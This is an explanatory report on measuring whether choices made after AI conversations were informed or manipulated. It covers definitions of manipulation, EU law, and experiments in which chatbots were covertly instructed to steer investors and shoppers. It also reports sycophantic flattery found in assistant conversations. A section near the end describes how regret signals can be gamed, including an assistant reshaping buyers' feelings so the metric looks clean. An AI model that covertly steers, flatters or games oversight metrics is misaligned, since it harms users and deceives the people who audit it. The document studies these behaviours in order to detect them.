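# Measuring whether users' choices were informed or manipulated after an AI interaction

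## What makes a choice informed, mistaken or manipulated

People now buy, subscribe, invest and change their minds during conversations with AI systems. The company running the system can easily count these decisions, but it is much harder to tell which were based on a sound understanding of the options and which the system caused by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. Marketers use the word *conversion* for a decision the company wanted, which can be a donation or a changed opinion as well as a purchase.

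In a hypothetical example, an online appliance shop's AI assistant sells a one-year insurance plan for €180. The insurer pays a commission on every sale, and the shop has set up the assistant to sell. Four customers buy the plan on the same day. The first has read the exclusions and wants the cover. The second skimmed past the exclusions, although the assistant stated them plainly. The third believes the plan covers her eight-year-old washing machine, because the assistant praised the fast handling of claims and left out the five-year age limit. The fourth understands the plan, but bought it after the assistant repeatedly brought up a flood he had mentioned. The sales record lists the same product, price and date for all four purchases.

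Several companies are already trying out advertising and sponsored recommendations inside AI assistants, as Yashee wrote in the Indian Express in 2026, introducing an interview with Ryan Liu of Princeton University. Liu and his colleagues tested how language models behave when a sponsor's interests conflict with the user's. When asked for help with money troubles, all but one of the models recommended a sponsored payday loan (a short-term loan at very high interest) more than 60% of the time. In one setting, Google's Gemini 3 Pro recommended an expensive sponsored product 74% of the time to users who seemed to have high incomes, and 27% of the time to users who seemed to have low ones. These figures don't show whether real borrowers would have followed the recommendations, or how well they would have understood what they were choosing. Their understanding is a concern because, as Liu points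 out, an advertisement in a chat can be a single phrase in the middle of an answer, without the borders that mark off a sponsored post on Instagram.

### Understanding and error

A person makes an *informed choice* when she adequately understands the options, including doing nothing. Adequate understanding can be far from complete, since hardly anyone reads a whole policy. For the insurance plan, she would need to know the price, the main exclusions and the rough cost of a repair, because an error about any of these could change her decision. Exactly how much understanding is enough is a matter of judgement, and honest assessors may disagree.

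A *mistaken choice* is one in which an error of fact or reasoning leads a person to an option that serves her own aims worse than another available one. The choice is judged by what she could have known at the time. A customer who pays €180 for a year's appliance cover and never needs it has not thereby made a mistake, since she got the protection she paid for. Mistakes are therefore hard to prove from outside, because a plan that looks like poor value to one person may suit someone who dreads a sudden bill. The exception is a *dominated option*, which is worse than an available alternative in every possible outcome. If the shop also offers the same cover for €150, paying €180 is a mistake whatever the customer's attitude to risk. A customer who has understood nothing may still pick the right plan by luck, so an uninformed choice need not be a mistaken one.

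### Persuasion and manipulation

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) describes non-manipulative persuasion as giving people facts and reasons in a sufficiently fair and neutral way. Such persuasion can also change people's minds or sell them insurance, so a change of opinion or a purchase is not by itself evidence of manipulation. Most philosophers also distinguish manipulation from coercion, which works openly through force or threats, but they agree much less on what manipulation is.

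*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. But people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulation even though they are hard to miss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out in its 2026 revision. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their aim, though the influence itself may be in plain view. This accounts for a friendly adviser who is secretly on commission, but not for a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the teenager's aim is obvious.

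AI research has largely adopted the idea that manipulation involves a concealed aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as a system covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective the user cannot see. This definition is practical for experiments because researchers can create manipulation by giving a model a *hidden objective*, a goal the user doesn't know about. The paper reports a study that did this with 488 participants who came to the model for advice.

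Sunstein considers an attempt to influence someone's choice manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" their capacity to reflect and deliberate. Ten years later, in *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) describes manipulation as influence that does not respect that capacity, and grants that no single definition covers every case. He deliberately left "sufficiently" open in the earlier definition because manipulation comes in degrees. He also writes that the distinguishing mark of manipulation is often "a justified sense of ex post betrayal". Researchers can ask people afterwards whether they feel betrayed, but someone else has to establish whether the feeling is justified, and people who never find out what happened won't report it.

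The philosopher Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation by the state of mind that the influence aims to produce. He argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards, and that manipulating someone means trying to make their state of mind fall short of them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and fear should fit the danger. His 2025 "Mistake Account" extends the idea to pressure, which he says works by getting people to act against their better judgement. Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose standards count. Some use the influencer's own view of what is true or fitting, while others use an objective standard. The influencer's view is hard to use when the influencer is a language model, because an assessor would have to know what the model takes to be true.

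### Three hard cases

The accounts look similar until one applies them to particular conversations. True statements alone can mislead, as they did the customer with the old washing machine. Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) gives the example of an airline ticket at "just $199" whose unmentioned fees bring the total to $299, and classes it as deception without a lie. Noggle's account covers this case because the seller wants the buyer to have a false belief about the price. Sunstein's account also covers it, as does the hidden-influence account if the buyer could not easily notice the gap.

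The assistant's selection of facts is a problem if it was apt to leave the customer with a false belief about something that bears on her decision. No answer can mention everything, but that doesn't excuse a misleading selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a good reply to arguments of this kind. Passengers on a crowded train will inevitably bump into one another, but this doesn't entitle anyone to shove a rival out of the door. Checking each sentence of the transcript for accuracy would reveal no errors, so an evaluator has to find out what the customer believed.

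Suppose a customer has no savings and several ageing appliances, all under the age limit, and would be better off with the plan. The assistant falsely tells her that the price goes up at midnight, and she buys it. All three accounts can count this as manipulation, although the philosopher Anne Barnhill, whose view is otherwise close to Noggle's, adds that manipulation typically or probably works against the target's interests, so this case may not qualify. Sunstein accepts that a manipulative act might be a good one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, few if any people defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

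This case is difficult for measurement. The customer will be pleased with her plan, may well claim on it and has no reason to cancel, so her choice will appear sound on any measure of how well the purchase turned out. Her *counterfactual choice*, meaning what she would have chosen under a stated alternative such as a neutral assistant, may even have been the same plan. Whether it is an error to classify her choice as sound depends on whether the aim is to detect bad outcomes or bad ways of bringing outcomes about.

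Finally, a comparison assistant that no insurer pays might tell a customer that his idea of insuring every appliance separately is unusually far-sighted, and he might then go ahead. Training can produce this kind of flattery, because methods that reward a model for responses people like can also reward agreeing with them. Smith and her co-authors note that manipulation may arise this way without any malicious instruction. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found emphatic flattery that confirmed users' grandiose beliefs about themselves. Severe cases were rare, and the most common severe category, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

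The flatterer is hard to fit into any account that requires a manipulator with a plan. Nobody is concealing a purpose, unless the model's trained tendency toward winning approval counts as a hidden aim, and it is unclear who is "trying" to corrupt the customer's judgement. Michael Klenk's account fits better because he sees the manipulator as negligent, using whatever method gets the result without regard to whether it shows the other person any reasons. This describes a system trained on approval rather well, though negligence is still somebody's failing, probably the developers'.

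Sharma and colleagues avoid the problem by assessing only the user, not the influencer. They ask whether the user's beliefs are inaccurate, whether his value judgements are no longer really his own and whether his actions conflict with his values. But transcripts seldom show a user's values or what he did next, so the researchers could mostly rate only the potential for harm.

No account handles all three cases well, but we can measure manipulation without one that does. Barnhill has argued that in applied ethics, identifying the specific feature of an influence that prompts the complaint often matters more than agreeing on a definition. In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as either deceiving someone or playing on a supposed weakness. Adding concealment to these two gives a workable test. A *manipulated conversion* is one produced by influence that deceived the person, exploited a weakness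 in their judgement or hid its aim. The test does not require intention, so a conversion produced by the flattering assistant can count as manipulated. An undisclosed commission does not make a conversion manipulated if it affected neither the conversation nor the choice. A *genuine conversion* is one that the person made with an adequate understanding of the options and without manipulation.

### Uninformed and manipulated are separate properties

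A genuine conversion must meet two conditions, and a choice can meet one but fail the other. Each of the four appliance shop customers is an example of a different combination.

| | No manipulation | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequate understanding** | The customer read the exclusions, compared the price with the cost of a repair and wanted the cover. | The customer knew the terms, and bought because the assistant kept reviving his fear of another flood. |
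| **Inadequate understanding** | The assistant stated the exclusions plainly. The customer skimmed past them. | The assistant praised the handling of claims and left out the age limit that ruled out the customer's machine. |

The man with the flood would pass any quiz on the policy, while the customer who skimmed would fail it even though nobody manipulated her. Her purchase was mistaken. Clearer presentation may help her, but it would not help a customer whose fear the assistant is exploiting. A company that reports only "informed" and "manipulated" customers has no category that fits her.

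### The wording of EU law

European law already draws on both ideas. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when the techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and so cause them to take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a regulator need not prove that distortion was the goal. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 leave lawful persuasion outside the ban. Most single sales of a €180 plan very likely fall outside it too, because they would not meet the harm threshold.

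Consumer law has a lower threshold than significant harm. The test in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is whether a practice causes, or is likely to cause, the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" that he would not have taken otherwise. Such decisions include whether and on what terms to buy, and whether to keep a product or exercise a contractual right, so the directive also covers steering a customer away from cancelling. It treats a presentation that deceives as misleading even when the information in it is factually correct, which closely matches the washing-machine sale.

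Both laws depend on what people would have decided otherwise, which sales records cannot show because nobody can observe the same customer buying with and without the omission. An investigator can compare groups of customers who used different versions of the assistant or, as the directive's wording permits, argue from what is likely. The laws differ when the assistant tricks a customer into a plan she would have bought anyway. The AI Act requires a decision that the people affected would not otherwise have taken, so her purchase alone does not meet its wording, even if a philosopher would say that the assistant manipulated her. The directive's test is based on the average consumer, so the trick can breach it whatever she would have done.

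### The signals and who holds them

Only indirect evidence remains. A *signal* is anything observable after the conversation that someone uses as evidence of which kind of conversion took place. Some signals take longer to appear than others, and the party that holds the data is often also the one that earned the commission.

| Signal | What one observes | When it becomes available | Who holds the data |
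|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | Whether the person can answer questions about the options | Within minutes, before or after the decision | The operator or a researcher, if either asks |
| Belief shift | The rating of a statement after the conversation, minus the rating before it | Straight after the conversation, given a rating from before | The operator or a researcher |
| Disclosure test | Whether the person stands by the choice after learning how and why the system influenced it | As soon as someone explains the influence | Whoever knows the system's aims and asks: operator, researcher or auditor |
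| Later regret | Whether the person wishes for a different result or a different way of deciding | Days to months | The person, until a survey or complaint records it |
| Reflective endorsement | Whether the person approves of the choice after time to think | After a set delay, often weeks | Whoever runs the follow-up survey |
| Exit rate | The share of converted users who cancel, return, claim a refund or stop using the product | From the first days to the renewal date | The seller, and in part the payment provider |

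## How to tell whether a signal works

A signal is useful only if it differs between manipulated and genuine conversions. To check this, a researcher needs some conversions that have already been classified by other means. Medical researchers validate a quick infection test on patients whose status they know from a slower, more reliable test, but no such reference test exists for manipulation.

Ordinary conversation logs don't help much. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked an AI assistant for help buying something. Users wrote again about the same purchase in only 18 of them, and nobody reported buying anything. Tannenbaum, whose company helps brands become more visible in AI answers, had an AI assistant label the conversations. He had no confirmed cases to compare the labels with, so he could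 not report how often they were wrong.

Researchers can get round the problem by creating the manipulation themselves, or by giving people a decision with a provably wrong answer.

### Two ways to know the answer

To create manipulation, researchers randomly give users either an assistant with a hidden objective or one without. The two groups are then alike on average in age, wealth, gullibility and everything else, so any systematic difference in what they choose or later regret comes from the assistants.

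Random assignment matters because customers who choose to use a company's assistant may be different kinds of people from those who ignore it, which makes comparing the two groups unreliable. In a trial of algorithmic advice on health insurance, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (*How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, 2019) found that the consumers whom they expected the advice to influence most were less likely to ask for it.

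With random assignment, a researcher knows whom the assistant tried to steer but not whose decision the steering changed, since some of these people would have bought the product anyway.

The other method includes a dominated option, so that the choice alone shows whether someone has made a mistake. It doesn't show what caused the mistake, because people also make mistakes without an assistant's influence. It also misses cases where an assistant manipulates someone into a good purchase, as with the invented midnight price rise. Using both methods together gives much better evidence, and a group at the University of Bayreuth did so in an experiment published in August 2026.

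### A fund that is always worse

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave each investor 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth one pound. The investor decided once how much to put into an index fund every period, and the rest went into an account that paid no interest. Each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. The investor then chose between two providers, whose funds tracked the same index and differed only in their fees.

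Provider A charged 2 units on each contribution and took 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units on each contribution and took 3%. If an investor contributes *x* units per period, and one unit invested in every period grows to a total of *G* by the end, the funds pay:

- Provider A: (*x* − 2) × 0.91 × *G*
- Provider B: (*x* − 6) × 0.97 × *G*

*G* is the same for both funds whatever the market does, so only *x* determines which one pays more. An investor who contributes 45 units gets 39.13 × *G* from A and 37.83 × *G* from B. At 100 units, A pays 89.18 × *G* and B pays 91.18 × *G*. The payouts are equal at 66⅔ units, so A is better for anyone contributing 66 units or less and B is better for anyone contributing 67 or more. For any given investor, one fund pays less in every possible market, even though the fees look like a trade-off. Investors fixed their contributions before they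 saw the exact fees or received any advice, so the advice could not change which fund was better for them.

A group of 300 investors chose between the two funds without advice. Another 600 first talked to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. For each of these 600, the researchers picked one fund at random and told the chatbot to steer the investor subtly toward it without mentioning that it was committed to that fund. They didn't give the chatbot specific arguments or persuasion techniques to use.

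Another 600 investors used the same chatbot, but the researchers presented it as their bank's and told them that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. The researchers didn't say how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. In the remaining groups, the adviser was human and earned £2.50 if the investor took the assigned fund. Most of these advisers were ordinary participants, but 200 had listed financial adviser as their job on Prolific, the recruitment platform.

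Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table gives the share who chose it after receiving advice.

| Source of the advice | When the adviser promoted the better fund | When the adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay adviser on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

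The chatbot with no stated owner raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Sound judgement protected investors only to a limited extent. Among those who contributed 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, compared with 48.4% after this chatbot promoted the worse fund.

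The researchers randomized which fund the chatbot promoted, but they ran the treatments one after another on different days, and the groups differed somewhat in age, occupation and region of origin. The comparison with the group that had no advice is therefore less reliable than the one between the two columns of the table. Adjusting for the group differences changed the results only slightly, to a gain of 21.6 points and a loss of 30.2.

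Telling investors about the bank's interest did not measurably weaken the chatbot's influence. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of investors who chose correctly was 0.8 percentage points higher with the bank's chatbot than with the other one. The margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the study may have missed a modest protective effect. Greubel and colleagues note a similar result in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), where labelling sponsored products did not significantly reduce a chatbot's ability to sell them.

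Lay advisers also moved investors in both directions, though less than the bank's chatbot did. The professionals' effect was closer to the chatbot's. When they promoted the worse fund, the difference between their effect and that of the chatbots was small enough to be due to chance, but their group was also much smaller.

### Satisfied with bad advice

At the end of the experiment, Greubel and colleagues asked investors to rate their satisfaction with the advice from 1 to 5. The chatbot with no stated owner averaged 4.08 when it had promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it had promoted the worse one. The bank's chatbot averaged 3.98 and 3.76. Satisfaction was lower when the advice was bad, but investors whom the chatbot had pushed toward a certain loss were still fairly satisfied on average.

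These averages cover everyone who received the advice, including the third or so who rejected the worse fund. Those investors could account for much of the lower satisfaction, in which case low ratings would mostly identify people the chatbot failed to manipulate. To check this, we would need separate ratings for those who took the worse fund and those who refused it.

The gap in satisfaction also can't show whether satisfaction detects hidden steering, because the chatbot hid its aim in both cases. By the definition used here, an investor whom it moved to the better fund had also made a manipulated conversion. The gap may still reflect the quality of the advice.

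Comparing satisfaction between sellers would have been misleading. Investors gave the chatbot with no stated owner an average satisfaction score of 3.93 and the lay advisers 3.55, although the chatbot was better at getting people to choose the worse fund. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt an audit, but they add that satisfaction cannot establish whether the recommended product is dominated. They also asked investors how confident they were that they had chosen the better fund, but did not break down the answers by which fund the chatbot had promoted, so we don't know whether the steered investors felt less confident.

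### Shopping without a right answer

Most purchases have no dominated option, so researchers have to rely on averages. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) randomly assigned shoppers to a conventional search, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or a version of ChatGPT customised to steer people toward more expensive products. The 265 participants each had €15 to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and could keep the change, according to Zac and Gal's article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

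People who used any of the assistants spent more than those who searched, and the customised assistant raised spending the most, by over a euro on average. The products they bought were not rated any higher by Amazon users. Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to the assistants' tendency to recommend well-known brands, whereas Amazon's search favours best-sellers, and partly to the customised assistant's slightly warmer language. In one conversation, it suggested that a shopper looking for a black T-shirt might want something that felt "a little more premium".

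The shoppers didn't notice the steering. They reported less trust in the assistants than others did in conventional search, and found the task harder, but still spent more. Their lower trust evidently didn't protect them, so a company could not have taken it as evidence that its assistant had influenced no one.

This experiment supports a weaker conclusion about individual purchases than the Bayreuth experiment does. User ratings are a rough measure of quality, and a shopper who paid two euros more may have got a shirt she preferred. The results show that the assistants raised average spending, but they don't show that any particular purchase was a mistake.

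### Compared with what?

Every effect reported so far is a difference between what people chose and what similar people chose under some alternative. Changing the alternative changes the effect, even if the assistant behaves exactly the same way.

The Bayreuth results show how much a chatbot's measured effect can depend on what it is compared with. When the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors chose the better one. That share was about 28 points lower than with no advice, 14 points lower than with a lay adviser selling the same fund, and 3 points lower than with a professional selling it. It was 55 points lower than when the same chatbot promoted the better fund. Someone could truthfully report either that the chatbot was hardly worse than a professional on commission, as a bank might, or that it nearly halved the share of investors who chose the better fund compared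 with no advice, as a consumer group might.

No investor talked to an honest chatbot, so the experiment can't show how many more correct choices investors would have made without the hidden instruction to promote a fund. Honest help would presumably have improved their choices a great deal, since GPT-5 mini identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 trials when the researchers tested it without that instruction.

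Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that changing the comparison can even turn a harm into a benefit. He discusses a study in *Science* in which people talked about a real quarrel with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI. Those who talked to the flattering one were more convinced they were right. In one of the experiments, however, the researchers had told the non-flattering AI to regard the user's behaviour as unacceptable. The study compares two kinds of AI, but the person might otherwise have talked to a sympathetic spouse, who could be just as flattering.

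Tappin argues that no counterfactual is correct for every purpose, and this applies to the appliance shop too. To find out whether the instruction to sell makes its assistant manipulate customers, the shop should compare the assistant with an otherwise identical one that has no such instruction. To learn whether customers are better off since it introduced the assistant, it should compare the assistant with whatever they used before, perhaps a search engine or a human salesperson. A comparison with no advice is less informative about manipulation because it mixes the effect of steering with the effect of useful information. For example, an assistant that explains insurance well could improve the average choice and still frighten some people into buying.

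The choice of baseline also matters in the shopping experiment. The customised assistant's effect on spending is smaller when measured against ordinary ChatGPT than against conventional search, because ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini also raised spending.

Tappin found nothing in the EU AI Act or its guidelines that specifies which alternative to use as the baseline for what people would otherwise have decided. A company that can choose its own baseline will be tempted to choose a bad one that favors its product.

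### Error rates

Once researchers have known cases and a suitable comparison, they can count a signal's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of manipulated conversions that the signal flags, so low sensitivity means many false negatives. *Specificity* is the share of genuine conversions that it does not flag, so low specificity means many false positives.

Suppose that 1,000 people buy the appliance plan. The assistant manipulates 100 of them and, for simplicity, the other 900 conversions are all genuine. A month later, 30% of the manipulated buyers and 10% of the others report regret. These percentages are invented, but it is realistic that some people regret sound decisions and many manipulated people never find out what happened.

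| | Report regret | Report no regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Genuine | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All buyers | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Regret has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 90% here. Of the 120 buyers who report it, only 30 (25%) were manipulated. If the shop took regret as evidence of manipulation and refunded everyone who reported it, 90 of the 120 refunds would be mistaken, and 70 of the 100 manipulated buyers would get nothing.

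The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a reading should change one's mind. It is the probability of the reading among manipulated buyers divided by its probability among genuine ones, which for regret is 30% ÷ 10% = 3. Before the survey, the odds that a buyer was manipulated are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. For a buyer who reports regret, multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is the same 25%. One can combine several signals by multiplying their ratios if their errors are independent.

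The absence of regret has a likelihood ratio of 70% ÷ 90%, or about 0.78. It lowers the probability of manipulation only from 10% to 8%, so it is very weak evidence that the customer wasn't manipulated.

The result also depends heavily on how common manipulation is. If the assistant manipulated only 10 of 1,000 buyers, and the signal's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 102 buyers would report regret, but only 3 of them would have been manipulated.

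Estimating these rates is harder than the example suggests, even with random assignment. In Bayreuth, 65.6% of investors took the worse fund after the chatbot with no stated owner promoted it, compared with 36.3% of those who got no advice. The difference of 29.3 points implies that the chatbot changed the decision of at least 45% of those who took the worse fund after its advice, but it doesn't show which ones, and the others may have chosen that fund anyway. If regret had the error rates from the insurance example, and the chatbot had changed exactly 45% of these decisions, about 19% of the people who took the worse fund after its advice would report regret. A researcher who treated them all as manipulated would estimate the signal's sensitivity at 19% instead of 30%.

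### Groups and individuals

Signals are more useful for comparing groups, but the groups must be large because even a big change in manipulation may change the signal only slightly. Suppose the shop changes the assistant and the number of manipulated buyers doubles from 100 to 200 in 1,000. Now 60 manipulated buyers and 80 others regret their purchase, so the overall regret rate rises only from 12% to 14%.

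To detect such a small rise reliably, the shop would need answers from about 4,400 buyers of each version. This assumes 80% power, meaning that the survey would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, and a 5% significance level, meaning that it would report a difference one time in twenty when there was none. The usual approximation for the number of people per group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.12 × 0.88 + 0.14 × 0.86] ÷ (0.14 − 0.12)² ≈ 4,400

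The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. If only one customer in five answers the survey, the shop has to contact about 22,000 buyers of each version. A large platform could reach that many in an afternoon, but a small shop may never sell enough plans.

The two versions also need to run at the same time, with customers assigned at random. Otherwise a price rise that increased regret among genuine buyers from 10% to 12.2% would produce the same overall figure of 14% without any additional manipulation.

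Even a well-run comparison shows only that the new version causes more regret. The extra regret might come from clumsy explanations, which leave buyers uninformed without manipulating them. Manipulation becomes a much more plausible explanation if the shop knows that the versions differ only in the strength of a hidden sales instruction. An outside auditor who doesn't know what changed has to find out before drawing that conclusion.

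A signal can provide good evidence that one version of an assistant treats customers worse than another, but little evidence about any particular customer. A two-point rise in regret would be reason enough to investigate or withdraw the new version, but not to tell one of the regretful buyers that she had probably been manipulated. To judge that, someone would have to look at the conversation, what she believed when she bought the plan, and what the assistant's operator had told it to do.

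### Four routes of gaming

All these calculations assume that nobody is trying to improve the reading. Once a company pays its managers for low regret, or developers train a model to produce it, the error rates that researchers measured earlier may no longer hold. *Gaming* means improving a signal's reading without improving the choices it is meant to measure. A company can do this by accident if it tests many versions of its assistant and keeps whichever scores best. Gaming happens in four main ways.

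A company can *suppress the signal* by discouraging people from reporting problems. The appliance shop might hide its complaint form behind three menus, or have the assistant ask "Are you sure?" before opening it. If half of the buyers who would have reported regret give up, the reported regret rate falls from 12% to 6%, even though the shop has still manipulated 100 people.

It can also *delay the signal until after the measurement ends*. The woman with the eight-year-old washing machine will discover the age limit when the machine breaks down, perhaps seven months after she bought the plan, so a survey after thirty days will count her as content. The shop could delay the discovery for more customers by offering the first three months free, since many will not reread the terms until they are charged.

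The company can also *select whom to measure*. It might survey only customers whose claims the insurer has paid, or leave out everyone who has already cancelled. Selection can also begin before the sale, if the assistant learns to pressure mainly people who seem unlikely to complain. The result will then be too favourable even if every buyer receives the survey.

Finally, the assistant can *change the person so that the reading improves*. After the sale, it might congratulate the man who feared another flood on his foresight and remind him every few weeks how much damage water can do. He will then say sincerely that he has no regrets. If such messages reduced regret among manipulated buyers to the 10% found among genuine ones, the overall rate would be 10% however many people the assistant manipulated, and the likelihood ratio would be 1. An auditor with a better survey could find regret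 that the shop had suppressed, delayed or left out of its sample, but this man would have none. The auditor would have to examine the messages or compare him with similar customers who never received them.

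## Later regret

A buyer's later regret seems to be direct evidence about her choice, and a company can measure it with a short survey, but people regret different things. *Outcome regret* is the wish that the result had been different. *Process regret* is the wish that one had decided differently, for instance by reading the terms first. Someone who took an assistant's advice may also regret deferring to it over her own judgement.

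According to Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2022), in *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, the economist Robert Sugden thought that regret combines a comparison with what another choice would have brought and self-blame for choosing badly. People can have one without the other. After a year without a breakdown, the customer who read the insurance exclusions may wish she had kept her €180 but still think buying cover was sensible. The man who feared another flood may be delighted with his plan when a pipe bursts, even though the assistant frightened him into buying it.

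### Regret and luck

A simple bet shows how far outcome regret can mislead. Suppose a ticket costs €100 and pays €200 if a fair coin lands heads, so buyers break even on average. An assistant sells it to 100 people who know the odds and enjoy a gamble, and to another 100 after telling them that the coin lands heads four times out of five. Half of each group lose, and 60% of losers and 4% of winners later say they regret buying the ticket.

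| | Losers who report regret | Winners who report regret | All who report regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 informed buyers | 30 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 32 |
| 100 deceived buyers | 30 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 32 |

The likelihood ratio is 1, so knowing that someone regrets the ticket doesn't help tell whether the assistant lied to them. The survey would flag 32 people who made an informed choice and miss 68 whom the assistant deceived, including 48 who won and were content.

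Process regret could distinguish the groups, but only if the deceived buyers learned the real odds. A winner who learned them could be glad to have his €200 and still regret listening to the assistant.

### The Decision Regret Scale

The standard questionnaires for regret come from medicine. In *Validation of a decision regret scale* (2003), Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues tested five statements on patients who had made a medical decision. Patients rate each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The last column below is an interpretation of the wording, since the scale gives only one overall score.

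| Statement | Answer that indicates regret | What the person may regret |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision. | Disagree | The result, the way of deciding, or both |
| I regret the choice that was made. | Agree | The result, the way of deciding, or both |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again. | Disagree | Mainly the result, which the person may now know |
| The choice did me a lot of harm. | Agree | The result |
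| The decision was a wise one. | Disagree | Mainly the way of deciding |

To score the scale, researchers first reverse the answers to the second and fourth statements, so that a high number always means more regret. They then average the five numbers:

Score = 25 × (average − 1)

Scores range from 0, for no regret, to 100, for the most regret possible. Suppose the woman with the eight-year-old washing machine has just had her claim refused. She disagrees that buying the plan was right or wise, agrees that she regrets it, and strongly disagrees that she would do it again, but she disagrees that it did her a lot of harm. After the reversal her answers are 4, 4, 5, 2 and 4, which average 3.8 and give a score of 70.

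The scoring is easy to get wrong. The instructions in PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, an entry in a catalogue of research questionnaires, leave out the reversal and add up the items instead of averaging them. A researcher who followed them would give a person with no regret a score of 200.

Brehaut and colleagues tested the scale on four groups of patients. Answers to the five statements were consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.81 to 0.92 (the measure normally runs from 0 to 1). Patients with more regret were less satisfied with their decision (correlations of −0.40 to −0.60), had felt more torn about it (0.31 to 0.52), and rated their quality of life somewhat lower (−0.25 to −0.27). Patients who had changed their decision reported much more regret than those who had not.

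These results are good evidence that the scale measures a real feeling. They don't show how well that feeling identifies manipulation, because the researchers compared regret with other feelings and changes of mind, and didn't know which patients, if any, had been manipulated.

The single score also doesn't show what people regret. Joseph-Williams, Edwards and Elwyn (2011), in *The importance and complexity of regret in the measurement of 'good' decisions*, reviewed 32 articles and concluded that no existing questionnaire measured regret comprehensively. *The Regret Elements Scale* separates the feeling of regret from the thought that another choice would have been better. Researchers studying AI advice also need to ask whether people wish they had relied on the assistant less. They have to add this as a separate question because the *Decision Regret Scale* can't be adapted to include it.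 The terms of use on the scale's page at OHRI, the Ottawa hospital institute that distributes it, allow researchers to name the decision but not to change the statements otherwise.

### Regret without manipulation

Many people regret decisions that nobody manipulated. In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, 57% of patients reported at least some regret, and 12% scored 30 or more, classed as moderate to strong. Regret was far more common in *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, an online survey of 1,373 Canadians about the most difficult decision they had faced. About half scored above 25. Some may have received poor advice, but choosing between unattractive treatments while in pain can cause regret by itself. A company therefore can't judge its assistant by a fixed regret score, and has to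 compare buyers' regret with that of similar people making a similar decision.

Results also depend on which statement people rate. In *Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?*, the regret scores of 136 patients who had received vocal cord injections averaged 15.07 out of 100 on the statement about making the same choice again, but only 6.61 on "I regret the choice that was made". A company that wanted a low figure could publish only the second result.

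Some people are also more prone to regret than others. Diotaiuti and colleagues asked Italian students to imagine everyday choices, such as watching a film or cleaning the house, and then complete the scale. Students who said they usually decide rationally reported more regret, and those who said they decide spontaneously or put decisions off reported less. If real shoppers are similar, an assistant that sells mainly to impulsive people could have a lower regret rate than one that encourages careful comparison.

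Regret about AI advice also depends on social norms. In *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025), participants imagined being a new consultant who had prepared a report with help from either an AI tool or a senior analyst. In every version, the client was unhappy with the report and nobody had deceived the consultant. They reported more regret on the Decision Regret Scale when the help came from the AI, although the difference was smaller when colleagues or the boss normally used it. Regret may therefore fall as AI advice becomes more common, even if the advice gets no better.

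### Regret in conversations with Claude

In their January 2026 study, Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of regret in the 1.5 million Claude conversations, held from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as routine coding. A larger model rated the rest for their risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. If it rated the risk moderate or severe, it also checked whether the user had written anything suggesting that the distortion had happened.

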